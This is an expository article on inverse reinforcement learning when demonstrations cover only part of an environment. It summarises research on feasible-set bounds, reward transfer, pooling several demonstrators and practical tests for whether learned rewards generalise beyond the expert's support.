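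Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that some offline imitation methods based on learned values can fail to match the expert even with infinitely many demonstrations. These methods aim to achieve the expert's return without visiting the same states, so the learner can reach states with no demonstrations. The paper proposes asking the expert for actions along the learner's own trajectories, which requires the expert to still be available.

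### Limits on the feasible set from partial data

When a log covers only part of the environment, we may not be able to determine the feasible set, the set of rewards that make the expert optimal. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) instead calculates two sets that bracket it. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every version of the dynamics consistent with the data, and the outer set contains those that do so under at least one. The paper proves that these are the tightest bounds that can be learned from the data. It requires the expert to be optimal only from the starting states, so the expert's behaviour in states it never reaches doesn't matter.

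Suppose an optimal driver takes the detour, worth 8.1, instead of the short path, which slips into the mud with probability $q$ and is worth $9 - 9q(1-m)$. A reward $m$ for the mud fits this choice if $q(1-m) \ge 0.1$. The limits on $m$ depend on what the simulated runs have shown about $q$:

| Slip probability | Values of $m$ that certainly fit | Undecided | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | None | Up to 0.9 | Above 0.9 |
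| Between 0.15 and 0.25 | Up to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.6 | Above 0.6 |
| Exactly 0.2 | Up to 0.5 | None | Above 0.5 |

About 250 simulated attempts are enough for the middle row. More attempts close the gap between the two sets, but even the last row allows both $m = 0.4$ and $m = -100$.

Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm PIRLO can check any candidate reward this way. It computes the highest and lowest value each action could have, given a margin of error around the estimated dynamics. A reward certainly fits if the lowest value of the expert's action is at least as high as the highest value of every alternative. It is ruled out if the highest value of the expert's action is below the lowest value of some alternative. Otherwise, the check is undecided. Lazzati and colleagues applied it to recordings of highway driving with interpretable rewards.

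The two limits hold with high probability even when data are scarce, but to guarantee this, the bound on the amount of exploration data needs an extra term that grows with the sixth power of the task's length. The number of demonstrations doesn't depend on the required precision, because the expert is deterministic and we need to see each state it visits only once. If the rarest of these states occurs on 1% of trips, about 300 trips give a 95% chance of seeing it.

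Exploration data are essential for describing an expert who accepts a loss now for a benefit later. Suppose a driver pays a toll to save time later, and the log contains only the driver's own trips. For all we know, the free road is just as fast. A reward can then be certain to fit only if it gives paying the toll at least as high an immediate value as taking the free road. Lazzati and colleagues prove this for every choice in expert-only data and note that it brings IRL close to behaviour cloning. Once simulated runs show that the free road leads somewhere different, some rewards that treat the toll as a cost can be certain to fit. However, simulation doesn't measure how large a loss the expert would accept.

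### Planning with a reward from another environment

Hao and colleagues study what happens to estimation errors when we learn a reward in a source environment and plan with it in a target environment. The source data come from a soft-optimal expert, while the target data are transitions from any policy. An anchor normalisation selects one reward from the many that fit. Their bounds contain three main coverage constants:

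- $\kappa_2$ compares the best target policy's occupancy with the target data.
- $\kappa_1$ compares the anchor policy's occupancy in the source environment with the source data.
- $\kappa_{12}$ compares the best target policy's occupancy with the source data.

The designer can lower $\kappa_2$ by exploring the target more widely. The other two constants depend on the expert. For example, if the anchor policy is to give no treatment, $\kappa_1$ is large when doctors rarely leave patients untreated. A large $\kappa_{12}$ means that the best policy in the target goes to some places far more often than the expert did. In the mud example with $m = -1$, a soft-optimal expert enters the mud so rarely in the source that the ratio there is about 830,000, even though the best soft policy in the target takes the short path only 6% of the time.

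The obvious approach is to estimate the reward from the source data, then treat it as correct while planning in the target. Any error in the estimate becomes an error in the target reward. Recovering the reward requires solving an equation for the source values. A simple version is $q = 1 + 0.9q$, whose solution is 10. If training stops at 9.5, the error of 0.5 can carry over into the reward.

But the source equation contains enough information to correct the mistake. At 9.5 its two sides differ by $1 + 0.9 \times 9.5 - 9.5 = 0.05$, and dividing by $1 - 0.9$ gives exactly the missing 0.5. Joint estimation makes this correction implicitly by solving the source and target equations together. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the amounts by which the two equations fail to balance, the corrected target equation has the error

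$$\tilde b_2 = b_2 + (I-\Pi_\mu)(I-\gamma_1P_1^\mu)^{-1}b_1.$$

Here $P_1^\mu$ describes the source transitions when the anchor policy $\mu$ chooses the next action, and $I-\Pi_\mu$ subtracts the anchor policy's value in each state. A small error in the source values changes the two terms by equal and opposite amounts, so it cancels to first order.

Joint estimation doesn't correct errors in the estimated transitions. If the source equation is wrong, it moves the answer towards the exact solution of that wrong equation. If the first stage solves its equation exactly, there is also no first-stage error for joint estimation to cancel, so its advantage should be largest when limited training or a neural network leaves a sizeable error.

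Hao and colleagues tested both approaches in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight treatment combinations. The target differed from the source in clinical dynamics, discounting and temperature. The results below use 2,500 source episodes, 25,000 target episodes and the lowest target temperature, 0.05. Errors are mean squared errors.

| Method | Regret | Error in target state values | Error in source reward |
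|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 0.171 | 83.4 | 5.6 |
| Two stages, then a learned correction | 0.168 | 6.4 | 18.6 |
| Joint estimation | 0.168 | 6.7 | 4.8 |

Joint estimation reduced the error in the state values by a factor of twelve but regret by less than 2%. The two-stage policy apparently chose nearly the right treatments, even though the estimates of how good they were were badly wrong. Those errors would still matter to a hospital that used the predicted values to decide whether to adopt the policy.

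The learned correction produced an equally good policy from a much worse reward. It estimated the value of giving no treatment poorly, and because no treatment was the anchor, this error affected every other reward. A policy that performs well therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward is accurate. The joint method's gains were largest when source data were scarce, but Hao and colleagues say that it won't necessarily perform better in every finite sample.

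### Filling one person's gaps with other people's choices

Another expert may have gone where the first did not. Tran and colleagues give the example of a planner who wants to predict how commuters with different preferences will change their routes if a train line closes, but each commuter has used only a small part of the network.

The method allows each demonstrator to have a different reward. It assumes that the log-odds of each person's choices are a weighted sum of a few patterns shared by everyone, so the matrix of log-odds, with a row for each person and a column for each state-action pair, has low rank. It estimates the patterns from everyone's choices and each person's weights from that person's own choices. It can then predict what someone would do in a state that only others have visited, and convert the predicted choices into a reward.

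The number of visits to a state is a poor guide to whether this will work. Suppose there are two patterns, haste and caution, and the log-odds of crossing a muddy field are $a$ times a driver's haste weight plus $b$ times the driver's caution weight. If the only drivers who reach the field have (haste, caution) weights of (1, 1) and (2, 2), we can estimate $a + b$ from their choices, but not $a$ or $b$ separately. If $a + b = 3$, a driver with weights (2, 0) could have log-odds of 6 or 0, depending on whether $a$ is 3 or 0. More drivers with equal weights wouldn't help separate $a$ from $b$, but a few with a different mix would.

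Tran and colleagues call this directional coverage. For each state $s$, they calculate the matrix

$$\Sigma(s)=\sum_i d_{i,s}\,u_i u_i^\top,$$

where $u_i$ contains person $i$'s weights and $d_{i,s}$ is the share of all observations that come from that person in that state. An eigenvalue of zero means that the visitors to $s$ reveal nothing about one direction. If the two drivers contribute equally and we count only visits to the field, the eigenvalues are 5 and 0.

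Tran and colleagues separated the effect of directional coverage from that of sample size by deleting observations. In selected states, they deleted increasing numbers of observations from the people who contributed most to the best-covered direction. In matched control states they deleted the same number without targeting that direction, and in a third group they deleted nothing. After refitting, the error in the targeted direction grew steadily with the number of deletions, and the extra error compared with the controls was concentrated in that direction. Since the control states had lost just as much data, sample size couldn't explain the difference.

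The tests used a driving simulator, a grid of four rooms with coloured objects, and a recommender whose users tire of topics. The main experiments had five to eight demonstrators per domain, and a scaling test had up to 128. The table shows the correlation, with 128 demonstrators, between the learned and true rewards in states that a demonstrator had never visited but others had. The separate fits used the same formula for converting choices into rewards.

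| Domain | Pooled, 500 decisions each | Separate, 500 each | Pooled, 100 each | Separate, 100 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.84 | −0.10 |
| Four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Recommender | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.13 |

In driving, pooling helped most when each person had made only 100 decisions, while in the recommender it helped a lot with either 100 or 500. A simpler method that sorted people into four groups did as well as pooling on the highway with 500 decisions per person, but scored only 0.24 and 0.35 in the other two domains. Increasing the number of demonstrators from 8 to 128 barely changed the pooled method's correlations, perhaps because the first eight covered the important directions.

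These are good results, but "off-support" here means outside one person's support, and pooling doesn't help if nobody has chosen anything in the mud. The four-room correlation of 0.53 leaves more than 70% of the variation in the true reward unexplained. Tran and colleagues also applied the method's anchor normalisation to the true rewards before calculating the correlations, so the tests can't detect a normalisation that is wrong for the expert.

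The transfer test in the recommender made each user's favourite topic harder to find, which pushed users towards states they had rarely visited. For every additional 0.1 of occupancy outside a user's own support, IQ-Learn lost 17.1 points of return and the method behind the separate fits lost 17.6, on a scale where the best possible policy scores 100. The pooled method gained an estimated 2.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.2 to 8.3, which includes a small loss but nothing near 17 points. The evidence on transfer comes from this one simulator, because ordinary trajectories in the other two domains had already exposed most of what mattered.

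### A testing procedure

These experiments used synthetic experts, so the true reward was available for comparison. It isn't available for a real driver, so only some tests are possible.

| Test | What failure looks like | Does it need the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure reward error on and off the expert's support | Small error on support, large error off it | Yes |
| Leave a whole region out of the fit and predict the expert's choices there | Much worse predictions than for randomly held-out choices | No |
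| Freeze the reward and train new policies in changed environments | High learned return from places missing from the demonstrations | Only to score the policies |
| Refit with other seeds and regularisers | The same fit to the demonstrations, but different plans in the target | No |
| Normalise two rewards and compare them | A large distance in the target environment | Only if one of the two is the true reward |

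Holding out a whole region is a useful substitute for measuring off-support error directly. For example, we can remove every roundabout from the driving data, refit the reward, and predict what the driver does at roundabouts. This is more informative than holding out random moments, which makes the test too easy because the moments just before and after them stay in the training data. Holding out a region still tests the reward only in places the driver was willing to go.

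### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

A policy that learned alongside the reward may perform well because the two changed together. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze finished rewards and trained new agents on them from scratch. They had learned these rewards from simulated comparisons between trajectories, not from demonstrations, but IRL rewards can fail in the same way.

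On the simulated cheetah, giving the original agent more training raised its return but lowered the true return of the new agents. With more training, most of the compared trajectories showed good running, so the data contained little information about how to get from bad running to good. McKinney and colleagues think the reward network overfitted to the good behaviour and so could not guide new agents that had not yet learned to run.

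The failure was easier to see in a small environment with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The original agents rarely went outside, and the reward network sometimes gave places there a higher reward than anywhere inside. Some new agents went to these places and earned almost nothing on the true reward. Averaging five reward networks reduced these wrongly high rewards, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original one. The original agents performed about equally well with one network or five, so their scores did not reveal the problem.

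How long the new agent trains also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports near-optimal results from retraining in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But the glucose agent performed worse when it trained for much longer than during reward learning. The paper suggests keeping to the original number of training steps. That may be practical for one task, but a reward that works only when the optimiser stops early isn't safe to give to a stronger planner. A good test should therefore include some much longer runs.

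The new policies should also be tested in changed environments, as in Villin and colleagues' tests. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a network that learned to score an agent for reaching goal blocks in a grid. In a changed grid with an object that destroys goals, an agent following the learned reward would go to that object and earn nothing on the true reward. The network had apparently learned to reward a goal's disappearance.

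Average return can hide such failures, so it helps to record where each policy goes. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) shows example landings by a simulated spacecraft with wind added. The policy trained on the learned reward generally landed well but sometimes failed. When a real driver gave the demonstrations, the designer can list the places that each new policy visits and the demonstrations don't, starting with those that contribute most to the learned return, and ask the driver whether they are acceptable.

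### Refitting with different assumptions

Refitting the reward with different design choices can show which parts of it come from those choices. For example, the same 100 trips to the left gave fitted values from −0.06 to −1.02.

The runs should vary the penalty's centre as well as the random seed. If every run has the same strong penalty centred on zero, every run will return $m = -0.06$, and the designer may mistake this agreement for evidence for that value. With a centre of −10, the fit gives $m = -10$ and explains the 100 trips at least as well.

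We can then plan with each refit and score the plan under the others. Suppose the robot slips on the short path one time in twenty. Under $m = -0.06$, the short path is worth about 8.5 and the detour 8.1, so the robot takes the short path. Under $m = -10$, the same choice loses about 4. Scoring plans this way doesn't require the true reward, and it identifies disagreements that would affect the robot, which matter much more than differences in places that no sensible plan visits.

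### Normalising before comparing

Comparing two rewards number by number can mislead, because shaping and scale can change every number without changing behaviour. *STARC* (2023) proposes a family of distances that avoid this problem by converting each reward to a standard form, rescaling the results and measuring the distance between them. The standard form removes shaping and differences in how a reward is divided among possible next states. One such form replaces each reward with the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than following a fixed reference policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in a given environment, a small distance of this kind limits the loss from optimising one reward when the other is true.

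The distance between two rewards depends on which environment's dynamics are used to normalise them. In the original mud example, the expert dislikes either mud or the act of choosing "right". These two explanations differ only by shaping in the source, so their normalised distance there is zero. In the target, where nobody has to choose "right", they favour different paths by the same margin, so after normalising they are exact opposites. A designer who plans to transfer the reward should therefore normalise with the target's dynamics.

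Another option is to compare how two rewards rank a set of trajectories. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) does this because training a policy for every candidate reward would take too much compute in its environments. The comparison covers mediocre and bad trajectories as well as the best ones, but it needs a large and varied set. If no trajectory enters the mud, the ranking can't reveal an error there.

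Rankings of single trips can also miss errors about risk. An uneventful trip on the short path ranks above the detour, and the detour ranks above a trip that ends in the mud, whether $m$ is −0.5 or −3. But with one slip in twenty, the short path is better when $m = -0.5$ and the detour is better when $m = -3$. Ranking policies by their average return over many simulated runs would reveal the error.

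### Rehearsing with a synthetic expert

A designer who has only a real expert can still run the tests that require a true reward by using synthetic experts. The designer picks several plausible rewards, generates as many demonstrations from each as the real expert provided, and runs the same fitting program on them. If synthetic experts with mud rewards of $m = -1$ and $m = -10$ both lead to a fitted value of −0.06, the program can't measure how much the real expert dislikes mud either, and the designer needs to collect different demonstrations before relying on the fitted value.

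A rehearsal with synthetic experts will usually be too optimistic, because they follow the assumed choice formula exactly and real experts don't. It would be sensible to include some synthetic experts who get distracted, misjudge the slip probability or care about something missing from the features. Tran and colleagues list validation on real behaviour as an open problem for their method.
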